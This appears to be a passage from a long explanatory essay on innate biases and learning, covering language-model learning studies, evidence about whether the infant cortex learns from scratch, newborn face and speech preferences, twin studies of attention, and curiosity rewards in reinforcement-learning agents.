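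Some of these differences help the models and others hold them back. Written text already separates words and spells them consistently, so a model doesn't have to find words in a stream of sound. But a model can't see what people are talking about, ask for something or notice that someone misunderstood, so its failures don't establish that grammar is innate. The pairs of sentences may also overstate or understate what a model has learned about grammar. Critics cited by Bazin and colleagues point out that people can judge a sentence on its own, and that a model's probabilities depend heavily on meaning as well as grammar.

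Most of this work has been in English. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. That category should help show whether a successful design suits languages generally or just English, which matters because a child can learn any language.

### Giving a network a learned prior

Another way to study innate structure is to add some to a network and see how much faster it learns. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, aiming to combine the strengths of two kinds of model. Bayesian models with a strong prior can learn a simple rule from a few examples, but are too slow to learn from a large body of real speech. Ordinary neural networks can learn from real speech but need many examples.

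McCoy and Griffiths began with a prior over artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule. For example, AB, ABAB and ABABAB belong to a language whose rule is "one or more copies of AB". English has a similar pattern in phrases like "under the vase on the table in the library", where A is a preposition and B is a noun phrase. The researchers chose a small set of operations for describing the rules, such as joining two parts, choosing between them or repeating one. Their prior gives a higher probability to languages whose rules need fewer operations.

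They then transferred this prior to a network by a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. A program draws a language at random from the prior and makes a temporary copy of the network. The copy trains on some strings from that language and then predicts others. The program uses the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting connections, so that a new copy would learn that language better. After many languages, the network can quickly learn any language that the prior favours.

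The researchers tested the trained network on 56 languages that they had left out of its training. It learned from about as few examples as a Bayesian model, while a network with the same architecture and learning rule but random starting connections needed roughly ten times as many. The trained network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days.

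The network was also fast enough to learn from real speech, so McCoy and Griffiths trained it on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. It did better than a standard network on recursion (nesting or repeating one kind of phrase) and on priming (in which a recent sentence affects how a learner processes the next). So a prior that contained no English words or grammar still helped with some aspects of English.

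Because the two networks differed only in their starting connections, this experiment isolates the effect of innate structure more clearly than a comparison between a child and a machine. A suitable bias can reduce the data needed by a factor of ten. That figure is probably close to a best case, because the artificial languages were built from the kind of rules the bias was meant to favour. The experiment doesn't show that children have this bias. The benefit also depends on the type of network, since McCoy and Griffiths found that their method worked less well with transformers than with an older type.

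*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) extends the same procedure from language to concept learning. In both cases, people chose the prior. A prior this simple would fit easily in a genome, but some developmental process would have to turn it into wiring. McCoy and Griffiths do not propose such a process, or claim that human biases come from meta-learning or take the form of initial connection strengths.

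## Does the cortex start with knowledge or learn from scratch?

McCoy and Griffiths gave a network a bias by choosing its starting connections. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that evolution did not do this for most of the human brain. If he is right that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum are useless until they learn, any useful behaviour before then must come from the rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus.

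### What would refute the hypothesis?

The clearest counterexample to Byrnes's hypothesis would be a useful behaviour that the cortex produces and that the animal had no chance to learn. It is hard to show that one behaviour is real, unlearned and produced by the cortex. The last condition matters because the hypothesis allows for the brainstem doing a great deal without learning. For example, the brainstem alone seems to run the mouse's escape from an approaching bird.

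Many of the animal examples in this debate don't show whether the innate knowledge is in the cortex. Zador's deer mice inherit a style of burrowing, but that doesn't show which part of the brain contains it. Byrnes complains that Zador discusses learning in the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ. The study of newborn chicks that looked for hidden objects has the same limitation, since Wood and colleagues tracked the birds' movements but not their brain activity.

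Organised activity in a newborn's cortex would not by itself refute the hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch, because Byrnes accepts that the cortex has innate architecture and large-scale wiring. He also expects minor exceptions. Most of his confidence comes from assuming the hypothesis for years while trying to explain facts about psychology and the brain. He thinks he would have quickly got stuck if it were wrong. His experience is only limited evidence for anyone else, because almost any adult ability can be explained after the fact as the product of a powerful learning algorithm.

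### Which part of the brain moves a newborn?

Researchers who study infants measure movements, such as where a baby looks or what it reaches for, and often assume that the cortex produced them. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* that a newborn's cortex can't produce these movements.

Their best evidence comes from electrical stimulation of the primary motor cortex, which adult mammals use to control their limbs. In rats, stimulation starts to produce movement only about 25 days after birth, and then only simple movements such as extending a wrist. By day 30 it can produce grasping. In kittens less than 60 days old, stimulation causes movement at 5% of the sites tested, and this rises to the adult level of about 67% between days 81 and 90, several weeks after weaning. In both species, nerve fibres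 from the cortex reach the spinal cord long before this, so a connection doesn't show that the cortex can use it to produce movement.

The motor cortex seems to process sensation from the limbs before it can cause movement. In 20-day-old rats, its neurons fire only after a limb moves. In week-old rats, the red nucleus, a motor structure in the midbrain, already fires before a forelimb moves, and stimulating it moves the limb. In two-day-old kittens, stimulating the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives direct input from the retina, moves the eyes, limbs, neck, whiskers and ears.

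The human evidence is less direct. A stroke in an adult's cortex often causes immediate paralysis, but a similar stroke around birth usually has no detectable effect on movement until at least six months later. Some of the fibres that would carry signals between the cortical areas for gaze are not evident until a baby is at least three months old. Blumberg and Adolph estimate that cortical control of movement begins at three to six months.

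This would change how we interpret several experiments. In the 1980s, researchers showed newborns a pattern of slanted bars until they lost interest, then tilted the bars the other way. The newborns looked longer again. The researchers took this as proof that the visual cortex was at work, because they thought only the cortex had neurons tuned to the angle of a line. Later work found such neurons in the superior colliculus and the retina.

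In another experiment, newborns of French mothers lay face down on a small skateboard-like device and moved their limbs more when they heard French than when they heard English. The researchers concluded that newborns have cortical networks ready to recognise their native language. But the brainstem also responds differently to different speech sounds, and the effect did not appear in babies whose mothers spoke English.

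Blumberg and Adolph's evidence supports half of Byrnes's hypothesis, that the brainstem produces a newborn's useful behaviour. It provides little evidence about the other half, that the cortex learns from scratch. All these experiments would give the same results if the cortex were full of innate knowledge but could not yet move the body. By the time the cortex gains control, the infant has had months to learn, so any knowledge the cortex then shows could be innate or learned.

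### Similar machinery across the cortex

Different parts of the adult cortex handle vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, yet they look broadly alike under a microscope. The hypothesis of cortical uniformity is that they all run much the same algorithm. Byrnes believes this and thinks learning from scratch is the natural explanation, because one algorithm can acquire very different skills from different inputs and training signals. Engineers have used the transformer, for instance, to generate text, images, music and commands for robots.

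Most of the cortex has six layers, but some older regions have three, and one map that Byrnes cites divides the whole cortex into 180 distinguishable areas. He treats these as differences in settings and wiring within one basic design. As evidence, he points out that the three-layer and six-layer types blend into each other through intermediate forms. He would not expect those forms to work if the two types ran unrelated algorithms. A commenter on his post objected that regions also develop differently, but agreed that neuroscientists can usually ignore the differences without much harm.

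Even if the cortex is uniform, that supports a shared learning algorithm more than a cortex that starts without knowledge. Two copies of the same network can start with different connection strengths, as in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, and one can be good at its task from the beginning. Byrnes says he can't see how a uniform cortex could start with knowledge, but this is one way. The question is whether the genome specifies such starting strengths.

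Byrnes argues more specifically that it can't, at least in some places. Several brain regions contain large numbers of tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. Later neurons can pick out the combinations that prove useful. This is called pattern separation, and Byrnes thinks the mixing is random on a small scale. If so, no gene can determine in advance what a particular granule cell will respond to, and the neurons that receive its output have to learn what that output means.

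The argument is strong for the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion granule cells. Even if the whole human genome described only these cells, it would hold just an eighth of a bit for each. In fruit flies, cells thought to do a similar job are wired differently in genetically identical individuals. The argument is weaker for the cortex. The commenter pointed out that neighbouring cells in a cortical input layer usually receive similar signals, so evolution might be able to give the next layer useful starting connections without specifying exactly which cell connects to which. He also cited evidence that those connections are not random, although learning might have shaped them.

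### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Researchers can test more directly whether cortical areas are interchangeable by changing the input to one of them. In newborn ferrets, researchers cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. Its connections to the cortex did not change, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eyes.

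In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to lines at a certain angle, and neurons that prefer similar angles sit together. Around points called pinwheel centres, the preferred angle changes steadily, like the spokes of a wheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that the rewired auditory cortex also developed pinwheels, and that its neurons were tuned to angles as sharply as those in a normal visual cortex. Its internal connections changed too. A tracer injected at one point labelled about 12 patches of connected cells in both the rewired cortex and the visual cortex, compared with 4 in a normal auditory cortex.

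But the rewired map was less orderly. It had 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regular. The imaging involved only four rewired animals and three normal ones. Still, the results suggest that input determines much of the cortex's organisation and that something already present in each area limits how much the input can change.

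Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes another experiment, which tested what the ferrets experienced. Researchers rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go left when they saw a light with the normal side and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left. They should have gone right if they had experienced the light as a sound. With the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

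Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the animals used the rewired cortex to detect light, because destroying it left them much worse at detecting light but not sound. They deny that it had taken on a new function. Detecting a light does not require neurons tuned to angles, so the experiment didn't show that the animals used their new map. They suggest that the auditory and visual areas already perform similar general operations on whatever signals reach them. They also argue that a genetic blueprint constrains what each area can do throughout life, including the earliest stages.

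This is a good reason to reject the idea that any piece of cortex can do anything. It is less of a problem for Byrnes, since cortical uniformity predicts similar operations in different areas. The ferrets are good evidence for flexible learning machinery, but they don't show that the auditory cortex would have started without useful content, because new input can overwrite old content.

### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

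Adult monkeys and people have patches of visual cortex that respond much more strongly to faces than to other things, in about the same places in every individual. In 2017, Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues reported that macaques raised by caretakers whose faces were always covered developed patches for other categories but not for faces. Unlike normally raised monkeys, these macaques also did not look preferentially at faces. If genes specified the face patches, the patches should have developed even in monkeys that had never seen a face.

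The brain scans are strong evidence that a face patch needs experience, but we can't tell from them whether experience creates the patch or only maintains it. The researchers suggested that the patches appear in consistent places because newborn monkeys already have an orderly map of the visual field across their visual cortex. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces always activate the same part of that map. On this account, innate wiring determines where a face patch forms without containing any information about faces.

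The behavioural evidence is mixed. In 2008, Sugita reported that monkeys kept from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months preferred pictures of faces to those of other objects, and could tell individual faces apart, before they had seen a real one. After a month of seeing either human or monkey faces, they were good at telling apart faces of that kind but had trouble with the other. The two studies disagree about whether the initial preference is innate. If it is, it need not come from the cortex. The essay in Asterisk describes the superior colliculus as a second, mostly innate visual system that detects motion, threats and faces, and could direct an infant's gaze while the cortex learns.

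### What a two-month-old's visual cortex distinguishes

Brain scans of awake infants show that the visual cortex is organised surprisingly early. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 two-month-olds while they looked at pictures, and got usable data from 101. They also scanned nine-month-olds, many of them the same children, and 17 adults.

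The infants saw 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The adults saw the same 36 and another 36. For every pair of pictures, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of activity were within a brain region. These similarities show how the region groups the pictures. The researchers could then compare the infants' grouping with the adults', or check whether a grouping matched a rule such as "animals together, objects together". In the table below, 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. The ventral cortex, on the underside of the brain, is where adults recognise what they are looking at.

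| Comparison | Two months | Nine months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex, match with adults | 0.79 | 0.79 | |
| Ventral visual cortex, match with adults | 0.58 | 0.65 | |
| Lateral object area, match with adults | 0.12 | 0.30 | |
| Ventral cortex separates animals from objects | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Ventral cortex separates large objects from small ones | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

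The last two rows control for the colour, size, elongation and compactness of the pictured things, so those features don't explain the grouping, but other aspects of appearance might. In every age group, the ventral cortex grouped rubber ducks with the animals, and the researchers counted them as animals in the analysis. This fits grouping by appearance better than grouping by whether something is alive. The researchers had also chosen pictures that produced strong and distinct responses in adults, which made an adult-like pattern more likely to appear.

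O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the infants had learned these categories. The infants were 2.4 months old on average, so they had been awake for about 3 million seconds. An image-recognition network matched their brain activity better after training than with random connections, which suggests that ordinary visual input is enough to teach the relevant features. But two-month-olds see poorly, and the ventral cortex showed categories before the lateral object area, which comes earlier in the usual order of processing. O'Doherty and colleagues suspect that the cortex starts with some ability to separate categories and that experience refines it.

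How infants use these categories matters as much to Byrnes's hypothesis as where the categories came from. According to O'Doherty and colleagues, infants don't show the distinction between animals and large and small objects in their behaviour until about ten months. The cortex may therefore represent these categories at two months without yet being able to use them.

### Order that no sense organ supplied

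Some cortical organisation develops without input from the outside world. The visual cortex contains bands of cells that respond mainly to one eye or the other, and Sharma and colleagues note that these can develop even in animals that lost retinal input early. According to O'Doherty and colleagues, the regions that will later respond to categories also have their long-range connections from early infancy.

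A commenter on Byrnes's post used evidence of this kind to argue that the cortex has a head start. If researchers keep an animal's eyelids closed so that it never sees anything, its visual cortex still contains neurons tuned to the angles of lines. The commenter thought it made sense for evolution to prepare the cortex for edges, because the world has contained them for as long as animals have had eyes.

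Byrnes asked whether this would still happen without retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that can train a visual system before the eyes open. The commenter replied that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mice whose waves are less coordinated can't follow moving stripes properly. So at least some of this early organisation probably depends on activity, and Byrnes can count it as learning, even if it gives the animal a head start when it first sees.

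Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids* (2025) reports that neurons in this tissue fire in repeated sequences. Retinal waves can't explain these sequences, because organoids have no eyes, ears or body. Similar sequences appeared in slices of newborn mouse cortex, but not when researchers separated cortical cells and let them reconnect in a dish. The sequences therefore seem to depend on how the tissue grows, not on experience.

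This shows that development biases neural circuits towards particular patterns of activity, but not that the sequences represent anything. A learning algorithm might still be able to use them as raw material. Organoids have no behaviour, so they can't show whether the sequences would help an animal.

### Where the genome puts its variety

If the cortex mostly runs one algorithm while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many purpose-built circuits, those older regions should need more cell types. Genetic wiring rules can depend on cell type, so separate circuits for hunger and fear would need different types, while a learning system could repeat the same few types millions of times.

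Brain atlases, which sort cells by which genes are active in them, fit this prediction. Asterisk cites a 2023 mouse brain atlas by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. For a human atlas published the same year, Siletti and colleagues sorted more than 3 million cell nuclei into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. They also found high diversity among neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, even though these regions are much smaller than the cortex.

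In a second 2023 mouse atlas, Yao and colleagues identified 5,322 cell clusters and found more neuron types in the lower parts of the brain than in the upper parts, but the lower types resembled one another more closely. The number of types is therefore only a rough guide to how much genetic information a region needs, and it depends on how finely researchers divide the cells.

The atlases support the view that evolution put much of its specialised detail outside the cortex, but they don't show that the genome specifies more about drives than about knowledge. The hypothalamus and brainstem control breathing, body temperature and hormones as well as drives, and nobody has counted how many cell types serve each purpose. These regions also contain knowledge, since a circuit that detects an approaching bird encodes what birds look like from below, and a drive to look at faces needs some way to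 recognise a face. Starting connections in the cortex could contain knowledge too, without requiring many cell types.

### Does the early organisation guide behaviour?

Most researchers in this dispute accept that the young cortex is active and organised, but they disagree about whether it affects what an infant does. Aslin, Fox and colleagues, in *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition*, argue that behaviour and cortical activity match too well for the cortex to play no part in behaviour. For example, newborns look longer at face-like patterns, and electrical recordings show that their brains respond differently to them. Newborns' sucking also shows that they recognise their mother's voice, and recordings show that their brains respond differently to it. Aslin and colleagues add that Blumberg and Adolph have no direct evidence that the cortex is disconnected from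 eye movements in human infants.

A match of this kind can mislead. Blumberg and Adolph point out that a brain scanner, which can't separate events a fraction of a second apart, would have shown a young rat's motor cortex becoming active whenever the rat moved. Researchers would probably have concluded that the cortex caused the movement, when it was only responding to it. Similarly, a newborn's brainstem might recognise a face, turn the eyes towards it and send signals on to the cortex.

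Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, propose that the cortex has a weak influence from the start, which strengthens over the first year. They also object that brainstem control does not make behaviour unintelligent, since adults use structures below the cortex when they judge quantities or sort what they see into categories. That objection is fair, but it supports Byrnes's position equally, because if the brainstem can support some knowledge of number or faces, newborns could have that knowledge while their cortex had none.

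Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Infant action and cognition*, reply that stimulating the motor cortex in rats, cats and macaques produces no movement until a similar stage of development in all three. They see no reason to expect humans to differ. But they acknowledge finding no such studies of eye movements in any species, and eye movements are what most infant experiments measure. Their account of the human limb evidence is also inconsistent. Their original article said that magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex makes newborns move, while the reply says that it activates the arm muscles without producing movement.

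Even if Liu and colleagues are right, Byrnes's hypothesis could still be true. A weak early influence would refute it only if it improved behaviour before the cortex had learned anything, and a two-month-old has already had time to learn. The cleanest test would be to silence the cortex of a newborn animal and see whether the animal gets worse at anything useful. Byrnes has cited a 1982 study that came close to this, in which infant rats appeared to suckle normally after surgeons removed their cortex. But most people would expect the brainstem to control suckling. A harder test would use something that seems to require knowledge, such as finding a hidden object, in a species that can do it almost from birth.

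Byrnes would still bet against any innate predictions in the human cortex, but he has told another commenter that a few would not change his main conclusions. Even then, nearly all the information in an adult's cortex would come from learning, and the genome couldn't specify in advance which neurons would come to represent a friend or a debt. The signals that make such things matter to a person would have to originate outside the cortex.

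## What do innate drives add to ability, and what to values?

An innate drive affects what a learner wants and which experiences it has. Those experiences change what the learner becomes able to do, so a drive can affect ability without containing the knowledge the learner acquires.

A computer model of how infants might learn to recognise hands shows how this works. Hands are hard to find in ordinary video because they are small and keep changing shape. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman gave a program a built-in detector that contained no description of a hand or a gaze. It detected one kind of event, in which a moving object reaches a still one and the still one starts to move. The cause is usually a hand. The program learned what hands look like from images of those moments, without labels. People tend to look at what they are picking up, so the program also used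 these moments to learn to judge where a person is looking.

In the accounting formula, such a bias raises q, the share of experiences that are relevant.

### Newborns and faces

In 1975, Goren, Sarty and Wu reported that babies with a median age of nine minutes turned farther to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow a scrambled one. Psychologists mostly ignored the result, because other experiments had found no preference for faces before two months of age.

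*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes a repeat of the experiment with 24 babies less than an hour old. A researcher who couldn't see which picture she was holding moved it slowly to one side. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and a blank head shape through 21. So newborns are drawn to patterns in general, and slightly more to those arranged as a face.

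Morton and Johnson also explained why the preference seemed to vanish. Five-week-olds looked equally long at a face and a scrambled face when these were straight ahead. But when the researchers slowly turned the babies away in a rotating chair, the babies kept looking at the face for longer than at the scrambled one. Ten-week-olds preferred the face when it was straight ahead, but not when they were turned in the chair. Morton and Johnson inferred that infants have two mechanisms. One, CONSPEC, works from birth and turns the baby towards anything with roughly the layout of two eyes and a mouth. The other, CONLERN, learns what faces look like and begins to influence where babies look at about two months. In later versions of the theory, which *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes, CONSPEC lies below the cortex and guides the cortex towards faces to learn from. This fits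 Byrnes's division between a Steering Subsystem and a Learning Subsystem.

The babies are unlikely to have learned about faces in their first minutes, because staff in the 1975 experiment wore masks, and in later tests older newborns showed no stronger preference than younger ones.

Newborns may instead have no face detector and just like patterns with certain visual properties. In the best-known version of this idea, described in *Face Processing in Early Development*, babies prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, reply that neither newborns' brain responses nor chicks' behaviour shows a general bias towards top-heavy patterns. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns. In young chicks with no experience of faces, some neurons respond much more strongly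 to a face-like pattern than to the same pattern upside down.

An innate bias towards face-like patterns is therefore well supported, at least in several species. It makes little difference to learning whether one detector or several cruder filters produce the bias, because it only has to pick out faces from the other things a newborn normally sees. Morton and Johnson found that a checkerboard designed to suit newborn eyesight attracted babies much more than their drawing of a face did.

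None of these experiments measures how much learning the bias saves, since nobody can remove it from a human infant.

### Speech and Reynolds's attention hypothesis

Newborns also seem to prefer speech to some other sounds. In 2007, Vouloumanos and Werker found that babies one to four days old sucked more on a dummy to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds with similar pitch and timing. But in 2010 they and their colleagues found that newborns liked rhesus monkey calls as much as speech, while three-month-olds preferred speech. So the initial bias may be towards a broad class of animal-like sounds, and experience or maturation may then narrow it. Babies also hear muffled speech in the womb, so even the newborn preference could be partly learned.

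Attention to a speaker seems to affect what infants learn. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had nine-month-olds in the United States play with Mandarin speakers for 12 sessions. The infants learned to distinguish two Mandarin sounds that English does not use. Other infants, who got the same material on video or as audio only, showed no measurable learning. The groups' experiences weren't identical, because a live speaker can respond to a baby. Still, counting the words a child hears would miss this difference.

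In *An attentional-bias account of language emergence* (2026), Reynolds proposes that a bias of this kind explains why only humans develop language. He argues that evolution selected this bias rather than special machinery for grammar. In his account, infants tend to treat an event as reliable evidence when someone addresses them with eye contact and rhythmic, melodic speech. He works within active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its input and gives more weight to signals it expects to be reliable. He argues that the same weighting makes infants learn more from what they hear and brings their own sounds closer to it, so they need no separate system for imitation.

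His analogy is human echolocation. Some blind people learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. This complex skill comes from general-purpose brain systems, and nobody supposes that humans evolved to do it. A complex ability therefore doesn't prove that evolution built specialised machinery for it.

The analogy shows that Reynolds's account is possible. It is weaker evidence that the account is true, because almost every child learns language without training, while very few people learn to echolocate. Reynolds proposes testing newborns' preferences and brain responses, and running a simulation that varies how strongly a learner weights different signals. The simulation would be the most informative because it could change only this attention bias while keeping the learning algorithm and data fixed.

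*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from language models, arguing that their success is no evidence against innate biases but does count against the view that the necessary biases must be specific to language and absolute. One broader bias that helps these models is a preference for connections between nearby words. Language models don't need Reynolds's attention bias because engineers give them almost nothing except language, whereas a baby has to pick out speech from everything else it senses.

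### What twins look at

If drives direct attention, genetic differences between children might lead them to different experiences. Researchers study this by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Heritability is the proportion of a trait's variation within a population that genetic differences account for.

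In *Infants’ looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation* (2023), Portugal, Viktorsson and colleagues showed 536 five-month-old twins displays containing a face and four other things, such as a car and a phone. The infants looked at the face first in 30% of trials and spent 44% of their looking time on it, compared with 20% expected by chance for both. If infants learned about faces only while looking at them, this preference would give them 2.2 times as much practice as looking at random, although real rooms are not laid out like these displays.

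The same twins also watched videos of three women doing things that babies enjoy, and Portugal, Taylor and colleagues (2025) measured how much the twins looked at the women's faces (*Dissociable genetic influences on eye movements during abstract versus naturalistic social scene*). *The developing visual system* reports a study by Constantino and colleagues of toddlers watching social scenes. It also gives an estimate of how much infants look at eyes rather than mouths.

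| What researchers measured | Age | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at a face in a still display | 5 months | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Share of time on the face in a still display | 5 months | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Share of time on faces in videos | 5 months | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Looking at eyes rather than mouth | 5 months | | | 0.57 |
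| Ways of viewing social scenes | 18 to 24 months | 0.91 | 0.35 | |

Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a rough estimate of heritability. For time spent on the face in a still display, this gives 2 × (0.46 − 0.21) = 0.50, close to the 0.46 from the full statistical model. For the toddlers it gives 1.12, which is impossible, since genes can't account for more than 100% of the differences. The estimate may be too high because genes act in combination rather than simply adding up, because identical twins have more similar experiences, or because the correlations are slightly off by chance. The toddler result therefore doesn't establish that gaze is almost entirely genetic.

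The video result is also uncertain. A model that included the twins' shared upbringing but not their genes fitted the data about as well. In the model that Portugal, Taylor and colleagues preferred, 81% of the variation came from things the twins did not share, including measurement error.

A drive can be innate even if its heritability is low, because twin studies can detect a drive only if its strength varies between people. Nearly everyone is born with two eyes, so genes explain few of the differences in how many eyes people have at birth. Portugal, Viktorsson and colleagues suggest that turning quickly towards faces is so useful that natural selection has left little genetic variation in it.

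Those differences were only weakly linked to later ability. Infants who spent more time on the face understood slightly more words at 14 months, but this explained only 1.8% of the variation. The link was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for how early the babies were born, and they found no link with the words children said at 24 months. Having the drive at all could still have a large effect on vocabulary, even if normal variation in it has little. Similarly, children need an appetite to grow, but differences in appetite may not predict height among children who all get enough to eat.

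Infants' attention to people may come from several drives rather than one. Viktorsson and Astor (2026), in *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures*, tested whether 50 ten-month-olds preferred faces to objects, preferred eyes to mouths and followed another person's gaze. On average the infants did all three, but a baby who did more of one didn't reliably do more of another (correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.04). A sample this small could miss a modest relationship, and an earlier study of 12-month-olds found a correlation of 0.26 between following gaze and looking at mouths. The results still suggest that an engineer who wanted to copy human social attention would have to copy several mechanisms.

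### Curiosity in infants

Babies also seek out experience that has nothing to do with people. In a standard experiment, researchers tie one end of a ribbon to a baby's arm or leg and the other to a mobile above the crib. The baby soon moves more, apparently because moving has an interesting effect. Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues report in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (2019) that when the ribbon is tied to an arm, two-month-olds move all four limbs more, three-month-olds move both arms more, and four-month-olds move mainly the arm with the ribbon.

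Interest in the effects of their own actions seems to help infants learn to move. Three-month-olds usually can't pick things up, but they can if they wear mittens with Velcro on the palms. After two weeks of daily sessions with the mittens, infants explored objects more than untrained infants did. In another experiment, infants practised reaching every day for two weeks. Those whose reaching made the object move touched it more than infants in the comparison groups. These experiments show that feedback from an infant's own actions helps. They are weaker evidence that the motive to seek this feedback is innate, although researchers have found that newborns are sensitive to it.

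In 2012, Celeste Kidd and colleagues found that seven- and eight-month-olds were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising, so curiosity isn't simply a preference for whatever is least predictable. It also depends on what infants already know. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported in 2015 that 11-month-olds who saw a toy seem to pass through a wall later banged it, while those who saw a toy seem to float dropped it. The infants also learned more easily about the toys that had behaved impossibly. If the expectation that solid things block each other is innate, it helps direct curiosity early in life.

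### Curiosity as a reward in machines

Engineers began using curiosity because a reinforcement learner that starts with random actions learns nothing until it happens to receive a reward. The DeepMind system that learned many Atari games in 2015 scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to climb ladders, cross a rope and jump over a skull before getting the first points.

One solution is to add a small reward for novelty. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s, the bonus can be

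β / √N(s)

where β sets its size. With β = 1, the agent gets 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth, so it has a reason to go somewhere else. Exact screens rarely repeat in a video game. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind therefore estimated N from how familiar each screen looked to a learned model. With the bonus, their agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, compared with two rooms without it.

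The other common method rewards prediction error. The agent predicts what will happen, and its bonus is

‖prediction − outcome‖²

which is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the agent learns. This is easy to confuse with ordinary learning by prediction, in which a network changes its connections to make its errors smaller. The bonus affects the agent's choices in the opposite direction, by making it seek situations where its predictions fail. An agent that only wanted to avoid errors could sit in a dark room.

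In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI developed a simple novelty bonus called random network distillation. One network has random connections that never change, and a second learns to reproduce its output on the screens the agent sees. The second network does badly on unfamiliar screens, so its error measures novelty and serves as the bonus. With this bonus, an agent averaged about 8,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with about 4,700 for an average person.

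Later systems did much better. Go-Explore, published in its final form in 2021, averaged more than 40,000 points by remembering promising places and returning to them before exploring further. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which combined several novelty bonuses, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. The last game took it 78 billion frames, or 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. Curiosity thus let agents learn some skills that had been out of reach, but they still learned little from each experience.

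In 2025, Runpeng Dai and colleagues added curiosity to the training of language models on mathematics. Models rewarded only for correct answers tend to settle on a few approaches too early, so the researchers also rewarded responses to which the model assigned low probability and cases where its estimates of future reward differed from one another. This raised scores on competition problems by about three percentage points. In the same year, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their system Dreamer had learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without a curiosity bonus or human examples. But Dreamer received a reward for each of 12 steps on the way to a diamond, so its designers had supplied some of the guidance that curiosity might otherwise provide.

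Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would need a curiosity drive mainly at the beginning. A new system doesn't yet know that information is useful, but once it understands the world, it can seek information because doing so helps it reach its other goals. He also expects curiosity alone to be too undirected, since the system could study clouds forever and ignore people. He therefore suggests pairing curiosity with a bias towards language and human activity, which is roughly the combination infants seem to have.

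### Intelligence with atypical social drives

Wanting to watch people is different from caring what happens to them. Byrnes argues that general intelligence doesn't require compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness, because some people have very different social drives and are still intelligent.

His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, some of whom he has known well. They understood science, technology and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also answer questions about what is honourable or just, but the answers did not motivate them. He adds autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and S.M., a woman who lost her amygdala to a rare disease and, he writes, more or less lacks negative social emotions. Social drives in these cases differ from one another and from the average, but general intelligence is present in all of them.

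One clear case is enough to show that a particular drive is not strictly necessary, so Byrnes's choice of people who were doing well is a problem only if he wants to show that social drives make no difference to ability. In US monitoring data, more than a third of autistic eight-year-olds also have an intellectual disability. The same genes could affect both drives and ability, so this doesn't show that differences in drives caused the disability, but it does make the group as a whole poor evidence on either side. Schizophrenia often affects memory and reasoning as well as motivation.

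The people in these cases also still have many social drives. Byrnes acknowledges that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. He thinks everyone has the same circuits but at different strengths, sometimes so different that a drive is effectively absent. A person without compassion may still have paid close attention to faces and voices as a baby, enjoyed attention and wanted status. All these people also grew up among others who talked to them, taught them and mostly had typical drives. Their lives therefore show what happens when one member of a society has weak compassion, but can't show what a learner with no social drives would achieve.

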